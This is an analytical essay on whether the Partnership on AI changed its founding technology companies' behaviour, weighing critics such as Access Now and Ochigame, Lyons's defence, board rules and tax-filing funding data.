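# Did the Partnership on AI constrain its corporate founders? Assessments of its effectiveness and independence

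## What the Partnership on AI is and why its value was questioned

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco through which technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups draw up recommendations on developing and using artificial intelligence. Its full name is the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google with its London laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined them in January 2017. PAI holds meetings, runs research projects and publishes guidance, but it has no power over anyone's products. Between 2019 and 2021, journalists, a former collaborator and one departing member asked whether PAI had changed anything the companies did or had mostly helped them look responsible.

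### Founding, aims and leadership

According to *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016), the five companies wanted to "advance public understanding" of AI and to formulate best practices on matters such as fairness, transparency, privacy and reliability. Each would have one representative on a ten-member board, with academics and people from nonprofits in the other seats, and the group did not intend to lobby governments. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning and its choice for the board, said that bringing the best people into the conversation would "improve customer trust and benefit society". Even at the launch, Parloff thought the companies hoped, at least in part, to defuse public worry about AI.

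Most of the nonprofits joined in 2017. Intel, eBay, Salesforce and SAP joined that May, in what Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) called an "industry-led attempt to get ahead of" AI's social problems. So did the research institute Data & Society (2017), whose announcement listed the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) among the existing partners. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also joined, and Axios saw the presence of such advocates as a sign that AI would come into conflict with concerns about privacy and discrimination.

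Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser on technology policy, became the first executive director in October 2017. The Partnership on AI announced 21 new partners along with her appointment, adding to its existing 32. The new partners included Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute at New York University and the chipmaker Nvidia. Baidu became the first Chinese member a year later, according to CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI*. By the end of 2019 the partnership had more than 100 member organisations in 13 countries, according to its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2021).

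*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), given to Congress in April 2018, lists four goals for PAI: to develop and share best practices, give researchers and the people affected by AI a place to talk, improve public understanding, and encourage socially beneficial projects. Its first working groups covered labour, safety-critical systems, and fairness and transparency, each chaired jointly by one person from a company and one from a nonprofit. None of the four goals is to restrain companies, though Lyons did say that PAI aspired to shape "practices, norms, expectations, and behavior".

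Lyons left on 31 January 2021. She and Horvitz named Rebecca Finlay, a vice-president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research who already sat on PAI's board, as acting director in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair*. PAI hired Finlay as chief executive the same year, according to the timeline in its *Progress Through Partnership*. Nearly all the criticism from 2019 to 2021 therefore concerns PAI under Lyons, and for much of that time it was a very young organisation. Lyons said in 2019 that it had "barely been operational for a year", because six fierce competitors had first needed to agree on a founding memorandum.

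### What a company promises when it joins

Joining the Partnership on AI involves few formal requirements. Under the rules in its *Transparency and Governance*, an organisation applies, the board votes, and a company then makes an annual charitable contribution. The ethical commitments are in the Partnership's *Tenets*, eight principles that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Some are so broad that no company could object to them, such as benefiting as many people as possible. Others are more demanding. Members hold that AI research should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders", and they oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights.

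Because the tenets use the word "endeavor", a company that tries and fails has not broken them. Partners make a public ethical commitment but no legally binding promise about their products, and the tenets carry no audit, deadline or penalty. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, PAI's first co-chairs, told journalists on the launch call that PAI was not a regulator and would not sanction a company that violated its ethics, according to Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership*. Quartz concluded that PAI was "merely a forum to showcase best practices and share information".

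Lyons still thought this might work. She told the technology site VentureBeat in 2019 that organisations would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to write, and that PAI would equip the engineers and researchers inside companies who already wanted to do the right thing. That is plausible where the better practice is cheap, but much less so where it would mean giving up a profitable product, because managers can overrule engineers who want to follow a PAI guideline.

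PAI can fairly be judged by whether it changed the companies, even if its founders delivered the forum they promised, because its leaders also aimed to change corporate behavior. In the same interview, VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI's Terah Lyons talks ethics washing, moonshots, and power*, Lyons described the work as trying "to push companies to behave in ways that they're not naturally inclined toward". The Partnership on AI's *How We Work* also lists changes in partners' practice among the intended outcomes. Some who joined went beyond PAI's own aims and expected enforcement. Access Now's *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* spoke of helping to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms".

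### The charge of ethics washing

Technology companies were poorly placed to ask for trust in 2018 and 2019, after reporters revealed that the voter-profiling firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage. Companies including Microsoft, Google and IBM responded by publishing principles for AI. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites a survey of 36 prominent documents of this kind, in which the number rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018.

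In late March 2019, Google appointed eight outside advisers to a council on AI to supplement its AI principles. One quit within days, and more than 2,400 employees signed a petition against another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after forming it. In *Tech titans declare AI ethics concerns* (O'Brien and Lerman, 2019), the researcher Ben Wagner placed the episode in a trend of "ethics-washing", which he described as pretending to do ethical things to reach some other end, "like avoiding regulation".

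Green's definition is roughly that companies promote ethics research and discussion to defuse criticism and regulation, without committing themselves to ethical behaviour. This contains two accusations, one about motive (the company wants to keep regulators away) and one about conduct (the company carries on as before). Either can be true without the other, since a company might join an ethics body for cynical reasons and still change a product, or join in good faith and change nothing. The accusation about conduct is more useful because evidence can settle it, whereas outsiders can rarely prove a motive.

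Green gives the example of Microsoft, a PAI founder, which had published AI principles and promised not to deploy facial recognition where it would put freedoms at risk. It then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose facial recognition supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft maintained that AnyVision complied with Microsoft's principles, but former AnyVision employees said it did not. Microsoft was a PAI member throughout, so it had also committed to try to oppose AI that violates human rights. PAI's tenets included no procedure for testing whether the investment was consistent with that commitment.

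Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, itself a PAI partner, told O'Brien and Lerman that the corporate efforts were on balance "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but that it was still unclear whether companies would implement them.

The lessons of Google's council may apply only partly to PAI. The council advised a single company, which had picked its members and could abolish it at any time. PAI is a separate legal entity with its own staff and dozens of nonprofit members. It was better protected from sudden abolition than the council, but also further from any product decision. The council's collapse explains why people were suspicious of PAI in 2019, though it is not evidence that PAI failed.

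### Capture, and three claims that need different evidence

Critics of bodies like PAI also speak of industry capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it deals with. The idea most easily fits a government agency that gradually adopts the views of the firms it regulates. It fits PAI less easily because the companies created it, so there was no earlier, independent PAI for them to take over. But they could capture its professed mission, "grounded in the public interest", and the nonprofits that joined because of it.

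The accusations of ethics washing and capture combine three separate claims: that companies controlled PAI's agenda, that its nonprofit members lent the companies legitimacy, and that PAI did not change how the companies behaved. People on both sides have tended to conflate these claims, though a good response to one often does not address the others.

To show that the founding companies controlled the Partnership, one would want to know who chose its topics, whether the board or a funder ever stopped a project, and whether drafts softened after a company objected. The closest parallel is the European Commission's expert group on AI. Green relays the account of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on it, that only 4 of its 52 members were ethicists and that industry representatives weakened his proposed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should be banned outright. Inside testimony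 of this kind bears on control. A recommendation that suits the companies is weaker evidence, because the staff may have reached it on their own. A report that criticises some technology shows independence only if the founding companies make money from that technology.

A company gains credibility from sitting beside Amnesty International in PAI, even if Amnesty disagrees with it at every meeting and the company never interferes with what PAI's staff write. The relevant evidence for this kind of legitimation is who joined, what they got in return, and how outsiders interpreted the membership list. PAI named its members but rarely disclosed which of them had contributed to a given policy paper, as VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) noted. Readers who saw a list of a hundred organisations therefore usually could not tell which ones supported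 a particular paper.

The list has changed since. The Partnership on AI still thanks all the founding companies, along with the ACLU and AI Now, in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020 according to VentureBeat, no longer appear. Their absence doesn't show when or why they left, so it isn't enough to conclude that they too left in protest. But PAI's current list no longer gives the companies whatever credibility those three names gave them in 2020.

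The claim about conduct is the hardest to test, because it requires a comparison with what the companies would have done anyway. If a company adopts a practice a year after PAI recommends it, the reason may be PAI's recommendation, but it may also be pressure from employees, press coverage or the prospect of a law. Google gave up the drone contract after its staff protested, and Green argues that many improvements in technology came from this sort of organised pressure. Convincing evidence of PAI's influence would be a company that cited PAI's guidance when making a specific change and had no stronger reason to make it.

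Either claim could also be true without the other. Even if PAI were entirely free of corporate control, it might not change companies' conduct, because it has no means of enforcement. Pointing to the nonprofits' equal share of board seats therefore answers, at most, the first claim, about corporate control.

### Who assessed PAI, and on what basis

There are fewer assessments from 2019 to 2021 than one might expect from such a heated debate, and they are based on quite different kinds of knowledge.

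Some of the assessments come from journalists. Wired UK's *A global group is building a masterplan to make AI fair* (2019) is a broadly friendly profile of Lyons. It describes PAI's main aim as working out a "rulebook" for AI, but calls its proposed standards on algorithms in criminal justice "unenforceable", though possibly useful in getting developers to ask the right questions. VentureBeat was blunter that year, writing that the group "hasn't done much since launch", or at least less than one might expect of such powerful members. When asked about the charge of ethics washing, Lyons conceded to VentureBeat that there was a risk of people seeing PAI as "a fig leaf for industry". Both outlets were judging PAI's output when it had produced little. Neither reported a company steering PAI's work or examined what any member had changed.

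In December 2019, MIT Technology Review published Karen Hao's article *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something*. Hao argued that many guidelines were vague and that few companies could show tangible changes in how they evaluated products. Her strongest example is Google's council. She does not mention PAI, so the article reflects skepticism about AI ethics efforts at the time but is not evidence for or against PAI.

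Two assessments came from people with inside experience. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had collaborated with PAI while in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in the Intercept in December 2019 that its recommendations served a corporate agenda. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member, having found no change in the companies' attitude. Ochigame objected mainly to the companies' control over PAI, while Access Now objected mainly to how they behaved. Both saw things that a reporter could not, but only in part of PAI and for a limited time.

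Green's paper is the main academic treatment, but it names PAI as one of several industry coalitions and then relies on Ochigame for what happened inside it, so the two sources provide only one witness's account. The replies to Ochigame that Green collects don't add another, because the commentators were arguing about the value of "AI ethics" as a field and hardly at all about PAI. Some thought Ochigame had oversimplified and had denied credit to the scholars and activists behind real reforms, while Safiya Noble, a scholar of algorithmic discrimination, called the article "all the way correct".

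None of these assessors compared a company's practices before and after it joined. PAI was slow to recognise the need for this kind of evidence. In 2026, its tenth year, it announced a public tracker of what organisations are doing on responsible AI and an annual report on whether those actions produce real-world results.

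## The critics' case and the Partnership's answers

### Access Now's reasons for resigning

Access Now's letter of resignation from PAI, dated 13 October 2020, is brief and polite. The digital rights group thanked PAI for a new forum and said it had learned from talking to other members. It complained that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking, that the companies had not changed, and that PAI's publications were of little use to an organisation that wants some technologies banned. It did not accuse anyone of ethics washing or allege that a company had blocked or softened anything PAI wrote.

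Access Now wrote of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI. It had been a member for a year and could well have noticed such a trend, but it gave no example. VentureBeat reported that nonprofits made up more than half of the membership at the time, though they could still have had little say over the work. Lyons did not address Access Now's claim in the reply that VentureBeat printed. Green later wrote that PAI's civil society partners "do not appear to have significant influence", but cited only Access Now's letter, so this is not independent evidence.

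Access Now said it "did not find" that PAI had changed the companies' attitude or got them to consult civil society systematically. It was well placed to judge consultation, because it was one of the groups the companies would have consulted, but less well placed to judge what went on inside them. A company can change how it reviews a product without telling the nonprofits it meets a few times a year, so failing to find a change is weaker evidence than finding that nothing changed.

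Etulain, Barry and Horváth documented this difficulty in their 2022 evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a $26 million philanthropic programme led by the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Several grantees said that technology companies rarely reveal whose advice they have taken. Some grantees could not report their influence because they had signed confidentiality agreements or feared losing access. The evaluators did not judge PAI. They quoted Access Now's letter once, as background on industry power, and Access Now was itself a grantee, so the evaluation does not independently confirm the complaint.

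Amazon publicly credited a paper by three Oxford academics for bias tests it added to SageMaker Clarify, a tool its cloud customers use to check their AI systems for discrimination. Companies can therefore acknowledge outside influence when they want to. PAI's founders had good reason to credit PAI in the same way, since a named example would have helped answer their critics, but Lyons gave no example that specific in 2020.

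Access Now's complaint about PAI's publications was instead a disagreement over policy. Access Now favours red lines and human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights. It rejected approaches based on ethics, risk management or "sandboxing", in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, on which PAI had taken no position. Access Now accepted that PAI could not bring its output into line with these demands.

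This disagreement would exist even if PAI's staff were wholly independent and the companies listened closely to them. PAI's members included both sellers of facial recognition and groups campaigning to ban it, and they would not have agreed on a ban even if all of them had acted in good faith. Someone who thinks careful rules can make the technology acceptable might have found the same publications useful.

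Corporate power still matters because seeking consensus favours whoever is content with the status quo. A company can keep selling facial recognition without any help from PAI, but an opponent of the technology gains only if PAI takes a position. The companies' products are therefore fairly safe from PAI even if nobody interferes with a draft. Calling this capture would be a stretch, but it does limit what an organisation like Access Now could have gained from membership.

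### What Access Now had hoped for

Access Now was already sceptical of ethics as a policy tool when it joined PAI, about a year before it resigned. It said that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and had to be matched by enforcing existing safeguards and developing new, binding ones. It planned to contribute research on how AI affects human rights, write recommendations that members could apply in their everyday practice, and press for enforcement. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Access Now saw PAI as a chance to continue that work on a larger scale.

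PAI had never offered binding safeguards. At the launch, IBM's Guruduth Banavar acknowledged that the group's work was in effect advisory and would not stop rogue uses of AI, as Selyukh (2016) reported for NPR. Part of Access Now's disappointment was therefore predictable, because the founders had ruled out enforcement.

Access Now also wanted to influence corporate behaviour, which Lyons had described in 2019 as the purpose of PAI's work. Its complaint that the companies had not changed is therefore more damaging, if correct, than its complaint that PAI had not adopted red lines, because influencing companies was PAI's own aim and adopting red lines was Access Now's.

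### Ochigame's case for quitting

Rodrigo Ochigame had made a broader accusation ten months earlier, in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*. Ochigame wrote that a government can leave companies to follow voluntary principles on a controversial technology, require technical adjustments that don't cost them much profit, or restrict or ban the technology. Companies, Ochigame argued, are comfortable with the first two. Large ones may even prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford the specialist teams needed to comply with it.

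Facial recognition was the main example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft lobbied for less restrictive laws that would require adjustments such as testing for bias, most notably in Washington state. On this account, talk of "fair" or "responsible" AI suits Microsoft's position because it shifts the question from whether to use a technology to how to improve it.

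In December 2018, Ochigame and three colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, which was a PAI member, objected that PAI's policy recommendations consistently matched this corporate agenda. They cited a draft statement on pretrial risk assessment tools, which they thought treated a political problem as a technical one. One colleague wrote in an email that the presence of the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits gave PAI legitimacy, although "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI." Ochigame proposed to "quit PAI, make a public statement, and form a counter alliance", and a colleague suggested giving the money the lab spent to support PAI to groups working on criminal justice. The group urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave PAI, but he kept the lab in.

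This argument is weakest where it infers corporate influence from matching recommendations. PAI might have recommended technical adjustments because companies steered it, because its staff believed in them, or because such different members could not agree on anything stronger. Ochigame does not describe any company asking for a change to a text. PAI's staff added a point to the final statement after criticism. Ochigame considered this a meek concession, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nonprofit members had no power.

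Ochigame also took part in the dispute, having worked for 14 months as a graduate student researcher in Ito's AI ethics group and left in August 2019, immediately after Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame had also volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group in the coalition opposing the pretrial tools. The article discloses all of this, and none of it makes the account false. But Ochigame saw PAI from inside one member organisation, and most of the events described took place between November 2018 and January 2019, when PAI's programmes had barely begun.

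Much of the evidence is private, and the emails are the strongest part of it. In one, Ito complained to a financier that PAI watered down the lab's objections. The people writing these emails had no reason to tailor them to the public, and they wrote months before the Epstein scandal gave anyone a motive to turn on Ito. But readers have only the passages that Ochigame selected, and the colleagues are anonymous.

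The most striking claim is Ochigame's account of a January 2019 meeting between Ito and Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair from DeepMind. According to Ochigame, who was there, the two men talked about AI ethics having turned into "whitewashing", and both said they had started with better intentions. An email Ito sent while planning the meeting supports part of this. He wrote that Suleyman had meant PAI to be more substantive than whitewashing, and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". The email is good evidence of what Ito thought of PAI. The only evidence of Suleyman's view is Ochigame's summary, which quotes none of his sentences and is about AI ethics in general. Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment, and the article includes no reply from PAI.

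Academics have taken the article seriously enough to reprint it in *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection on AI ethics. But the reprint doesn't corroborate the article's account of what happened inside PAI, and nobody else who attended the meeting appears to have described it publicly.

### Lyons's defence

Lyons made PAI's case most fully in an August 2019 interview with VentureBeat. Her central claim was that behaviour changes at scale only when the most powerful institutions take part in discussions with the least powerful. The companies decide which AI systems reach the public, so a coalition that excluded them would look more independent but have less access to the engineers and researchers who make the decisions. Lyons added that AI researchers, not the companies' communications departments, had founded PAI.

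She acknowledged that the participants were not equals. Nonprofits lack staff and money, so PAI thought it had to offer them financial support to take part. She said that companies could not veto PAI's work on the grounds that "it might make them look less than great". She also wanted the companies to bring their hardest questions to the group and accept more scrutiny than they were used to. PAI tried to choose projects that no other organisation could manage, such as a working group on AI-generated media that brought together social media platforms, the BBC and the New York Times.

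This argument is stronger than PAI's critics tend to acknowledge. Even companies that aren't virtuous have a practical reason to meet with competitors, since a company can adopt a costly safeguard more easily if its rivals adopt it too.

The assurance about vetoes is compatible with nearly everything Ochigame described, because Ochigame never alleged a veto. A company doesn't need to block a finished paper if staff anticipate its objections while drafting, or if nobody proposes the topic. Lyons told VentureBeat in 2019 that power was "one of if not the central question" in AI ethics. By October 2020, she said, PAI had produced no research and formed no steering committee on how AI concentrates power in the technology companies. A congressional subcommittee had concluded the week before that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. PAI did have a project on sharing AI's economic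 gains more widely. There is no sign that a company objected to a more pointed project, but a rule against vetoes would not have helped if nobody had proposed such a project.

Lyons's belief that companies would feel bound by standards they had helped to write has since met some scepticism from within industry. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 13 people from organisations that had taken part in PAI's work on AI-generated media, along with 10 government policymakers. One industry participant, who had worked on voluntary commitments, said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind", though they did help to reveal why companies sign them. The participant was speaking about voluntary commitments in general, not PAI's in particular, but had the kind of involvement that Lyons expected to create a sense of obligation.

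When Access Now resigned, Lyons mainly argued that PAI needed more time. She told VentureBeat that it had had only two years of programme work and that changing industry practice would take longer. She hoped its work with the companies would produce results over the following year, and said there was already evidence of "incremental choices" they had made because of PAI. She gave two weak examples. The first was that companies including Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a competition, overseen by PAI, to build software that detects deepfakes. Facebook had set up the competition, so its participation hardly shows that PAI changed the company's behaviour. The second was PAI's work on fairness and transparency, which Lyons said had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally, though she declined to name the companies.

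Lyons may have had a good reason for her discretion. She wanted companies to be more open about their difficulties, and they are more likely to admit to a problem if PAI does not publicise it. But her discretion also meant that nobody outside PAI could check her answer to Access Now's most serious complaint.

PAI's youth is a fair excuse for having few results, but a less convincing answer to the complaint that civil society's role was shrinking. If PAI's method was starting to work, one would expect that role to grow or at least hold steady. Lyons conceded that people might see PAI as a fig leaf. She also agreed in 2019 that they might come to see it as toothless, and she said that the problems might be too urgent to leave PAI the time it needed.

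### Members who found it useful

Some human rights groups thought PAI was worth their time. WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, ran a workshop on AI-generated disinformation in London with PAI and the BBC. WITNESS wanted to connect technology companies with newsrooms and researchers, and to help participants understand the threats and coordinate their responses.

Its executive director, Sam Gregory, said in the MacArthur Foundation's article *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* that social media companies had built their systems without input from civil society and human rights defenders, and that the failure to include them early had shaped what followed. His argument supports taking part while designs can still change, but it doesn't show that PAI changed any. The foundation has given PAI $2.6 million since 2017. Gregory has also co-chaired PAI working groups,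 according to his WITNESS biography, so he is describing a process he helped to run.

WITNESS and Access Now could both have been right about PAI, because they wanted different things from the companies. Access Now was asking them to give up a line of business. WITNESS was asking for better ways to detect manipulated video and for tools that take account of the people who film abuses, which a company could provide while keeping its product. According to his biography, Gregory's earlier work helped bring about YouTube's face-blurring feature, so he had reason to think that cooperation could succeed.

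A civil society participant whom Leibowicz interviewed gave a more ambivalent defence, saying PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but there was "just enough distance". The participant said PAI would lose its reason to exist if it did too much for industry. Another civil society participant valued early and continuing conversations, which allowed people to stretch their institutions' positions, roughly as Lyons had hoped.

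Leibowicz worked for PAI when she did the research and had led both projects she studied. She disclosed this, and PAI had no editorial control over the paper. But as she acknowledged, people who had agreed to work with PAI were likely to think such work worthwhile, and only three of her interviewees came from civil society. The interviews show that some participants saw clearly that PAI was financially dependent and still valued PAI. They can't show how common that view was, and they don't include the organisations that had left.

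### Whether to leave or stay

A disagreement about how voluntary standards affect legislation underlies the choice between leaving and staying. Ochigame thought that companies promoted these standards to avoid legal restrictions. Several of Leibowicz's interviewees thought that the standards made later legislation easier by producing agreement and evidence that legislators could use. Many interviewees also said that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation, and one policymaker called voluntary commitments "all bogus". A nonprofit that helps to write a good voluntary standard may therefore be delaying the law it wants, as Ochigame's view implies, or helping to draft it, as the interviewees' view implies. Neither Ochigame nor Leibowicz tested which effect was larger.

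Research on older bodies gives some support to both sides. In July 2020, three months before Access Now resigned, the nonprofit MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, the result of a decade spent studying multistakeholder initiatives that set human rights standards for companies. The study covered 40 initiatives, according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It found that such initiatives can be important venues for learning and building trust but "should not be relied upon for the protection of human rights", in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. All the initiatives examined had some way of assuring members' compliance, such as monitoring, reporting or a grievance procedure, while PAI's tenets have nothing comparable. If bodies with those mechanisms failed to protect rights, it would be surprising for PAI to succeed without them.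 That is a reason not to depend on PAI, but not necessarily a reason to leave, since a nonprofit could use it for dialogue and seek protection elsewhere.

The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation all led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition while they belonged to PAI, according to VentureBeat, so membership evidently did not silence them. Etulain and colleagues reported that the ACLU's Massachusetts affiliate contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance, which PAI's consensus process could not have delivered. However, these bans restricted governments' use of the technology, and campaigners could win them without any company changing its position.

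Staying in PAI still took up small staffs' time and kept a respected name on its list of members. Access Now's stated reason for leaving was about time. More governments had become willing to ban facial recognition in 2020, and it wanted to concentrate on work that would have more effect. That decision would have made sense even if PAI had been what its founders promised.

It is harder for a single organisation to deprive the companies of legitimacy by leaving. PAI had more than 100 members, so losing one barely changed the impression its membership list made. Ochigame's plan called for both resignations and a counter-alliance that departing members could join. Access Now announced no such alliance when it left.

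## Whether money and board seats gave companies control

### The rules for the board

Under its bylaws, the Partnership on AI (PAI) must have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. The original board had six directors from nonprofits, one each from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and one from Google or DeepMind, which alternate in a shared seat. The board approves PAI's research framework and strategy but does not decide the findings or recommendations of individual projects. PAI also treats its "primary" corporate funding as general operating support, so a company cannot earmark its annual contribution for a particular project. An older version of PAI's website, which still refers to Meta as Facebook, lists the same rules.

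These rules would stop one company from ordering PAI's staff to rewrite a paper. PAI's *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020) likewise promised that partners would "never individually dictate" PAI's decisions. But the founding companies share some interests, and a rule against individual dictation does not protect PAI from a preference they all hold.

If the board decides by majority, the company directors cannot pass anything alone, but by voting together they could block a line of research before drafting began. Lyons's assurance that companies had no veto over PAI's work does not cover such a vote. The board also approves every new member, and in January 2020 PAI was considering applicants only "on a limited basis". There is no public evidence that company directors ever voted as a bloc or kept a critic from joining.

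The first members of the board's nonprofit half came from academia and philanthropy as well as advocacy groups. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation, one of PAI's funders, was vice-chair from 2017 to 2023. So even when companies and nonprofits had equal numbers of seats, people who spoke for the public or for those affected by AI held fewer than half.

Whether company and nonprofit directors stayed equal in number is hard to check. ProPublica's page of PAI's tax filings, *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, lists twelve directors for 2017 but only nine for 2018. The missing names are Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and the academics Rao Kambhampati and Deirdre Mulligan, all from the nonprofit side. If the 2018 list is complete, the board had six company directors and three others in the year when one of Ochigame's colleagues complained that no nonprofit had any power in PAI.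 However, ProPublica's lists can be incomplete. Its list for 2024 has six directors, while PAI's own return has eighteen. Any imbalance may also have been brief, since two new nonprofit directors, Angela Glover Blackwell and Ayanna Howard, appear in 2019.

Every PAI tax return from 2017 to 2023 lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair. PAI's published rules give the chair no special powers, but a chair usually has a large say in what a board discusses, and Horvitz joined Lyons in announcing who would replace her. The board also sets the executive director's salary, so Lyons answered to a board whose chair worked for a founding company. PAI could have made its claim to independence more convincing, while giving up little, by appointing a nonprofit director as chair after the first few years.

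Under the conflict-of-interest rules described in Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, a director with a financial interest in a proposed transaction must disclose that interest and leave the room for the discussion and the vote. The rules would cover a proposal to hire a director's firm, but they do not obviously apply to a vote on whether PAI should study a technology that a director's employer sells. PAI also reported that all ten of its voting directors were independent, but for tax purposes that means the nonprofit does not pay them or do business with them, so an employee of a large donor can qualify.

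The word "primary" in the funding rule leaves room for companies to give other money for a specific purpose. In 2020 DeepMind funded a PAI fellowship on diversity and inclusion, which Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, announced at PAI's annual meeting in London. The fellow was to investigate why technology companies struggle to hire and keep women and people of colour, and PAI promised to publish the results. The fellowship shows that a company could pay for a subject to receive attention. It is poor evidence of a company buying a convenient conclusion, because the subject was unflattering to DeepMind's industry.

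The board has since grown to eighteen directors, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, and Horvitz is not among them. The directors include Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Joelle Pineau, then of Meta, as well as Esha Bhandari of the ACLU and Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation. Employees of the founding companies hold about a third of the seats, compared with half in 2017, partly because other companies such as Intel now have directors.

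### Income, spending and reserves

A company hardly needs a vote to influence PAI if PAI depends on its money to pay staff. PAI's Form 990s, the annual returns that US tax-exempt organisations must make public, give some idea of how much it relied on company funding. The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from ProPublica's page on PAI.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
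|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

At first, PAI's donors gave it far more than it could spend. In 2017 and 2018 it took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million, and the surplus was enough to cover almost two years at its 2019 rate of spending. It then ran a deficit every year until 2023, using up a total of $7.3 million.

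When critics were questioning its independence, PAI could therefore have lost several large donors and kept operating for a year or more. Donors had restricted only $1.3 million of the $12.0 million it held at the end of 2020, which supports its claim that most of its money came without earmarks. By the end of 2023, its net assets would have covered only about ten months of spending. A donor's threat to stop paying would have put more pressure on PAI then than in 2019, although nobody has reported such a threat from either time.

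### Who paid in 2020

Charities may withhold donors' names from the public, and the names are blank in the federal contributor list in PAI's 2020 return. But the same file includes a copy prepared for California that shows twenty names and amounts.

| Contributors in 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Facebook | $1,100,000 |
| Google | $771,939 |
| DeepMind | $578,375 |
| Amazon | $500,014 |
| IBM | $500,000 |
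| Microsoft | $500,000 |
| Adobe, Intel, PayPal, Samsung, Sony and SoftBank's US arm | $400,000 each |
| Three smaller corporate contributors | $210,400 in total |
| Five foundations | $960,000 in total |

The founding companies gave $3.95 million, about half of PAI's revenue that year. Companies as a whole gave about 87% of the listed money, although they made up only about a quarter of the members. Apple is not among the listed donors, even though it had a director on the board. It supported PAI with multi-year grants, so PAI may have recorded its money in a different year.

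PAI depended on companies as a group, but much less on any one of them. Facebook's gift was about 14% of revenue. Google and DeepMind, which have the same owner, together gave more than Facebook and shared one board seat. The participant who told Leibowicz that PAI had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy was right, but PAI could have survived without Facebook's money.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) would have found it much harder to survive angering all its founders at once than angering one. A paper criticising one company's product was therefore a smaller financial risk than research on how AI concentrates power in the largest technology companies. PAI had not done such research by October 2020. The funding gives PAI a possible motive for avoiding the subject, but does not establish that this was the reason.

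Much less money went from PAI to nonprofits. Lyons had said that nonprofits needed financial support to take part, but PAI's grants in 2020 totalled $222,869, under 3% of its spending. More than half of that went to Carnegie Mellon University for a research fellowship. WITNESS received $12,500 in connection with its role as a co-chair, and First Draft, which works against disinformation, received $20,000, described as an honorarium for nonprofit participation. Such sums might cover some travel and staff time but would not let a small organisation keep pace with a company that can assign employees to several working groups.

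Schedule A of the 2020 return makes PAI's funding look more widely spread than it was. To test for broad public support, a charity adds up five years of income and leaves out whatever any single donor gave above 2% of the total. PAI filled in only one year, left out nothing and reported public support of 94.49%, even though fourteen of its contributors had each given more than 2% of that year's revenue. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, since the return also contains one statement that nobody reviewed it and another that management did.

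In its 2024 return, PAI deducted $15.0 million of the $33.3 million that donors had contributed over the five years from 2020, because that amount was above the cap of roughly $700,000 per donor. Public support came to 52.39%, above the one-third a charity needs to pass. Large donors clearly still mattered, but the schedule does not identify them, so the $15.0 million could include a good deal of foundation money.

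The filings leave out most of the evidence needed to tell whether companies had control. They contain no board minutes, records of votes, or correspondence that might show donors attaching conditions or complaining about a project. Donors' names are available only for 2020.

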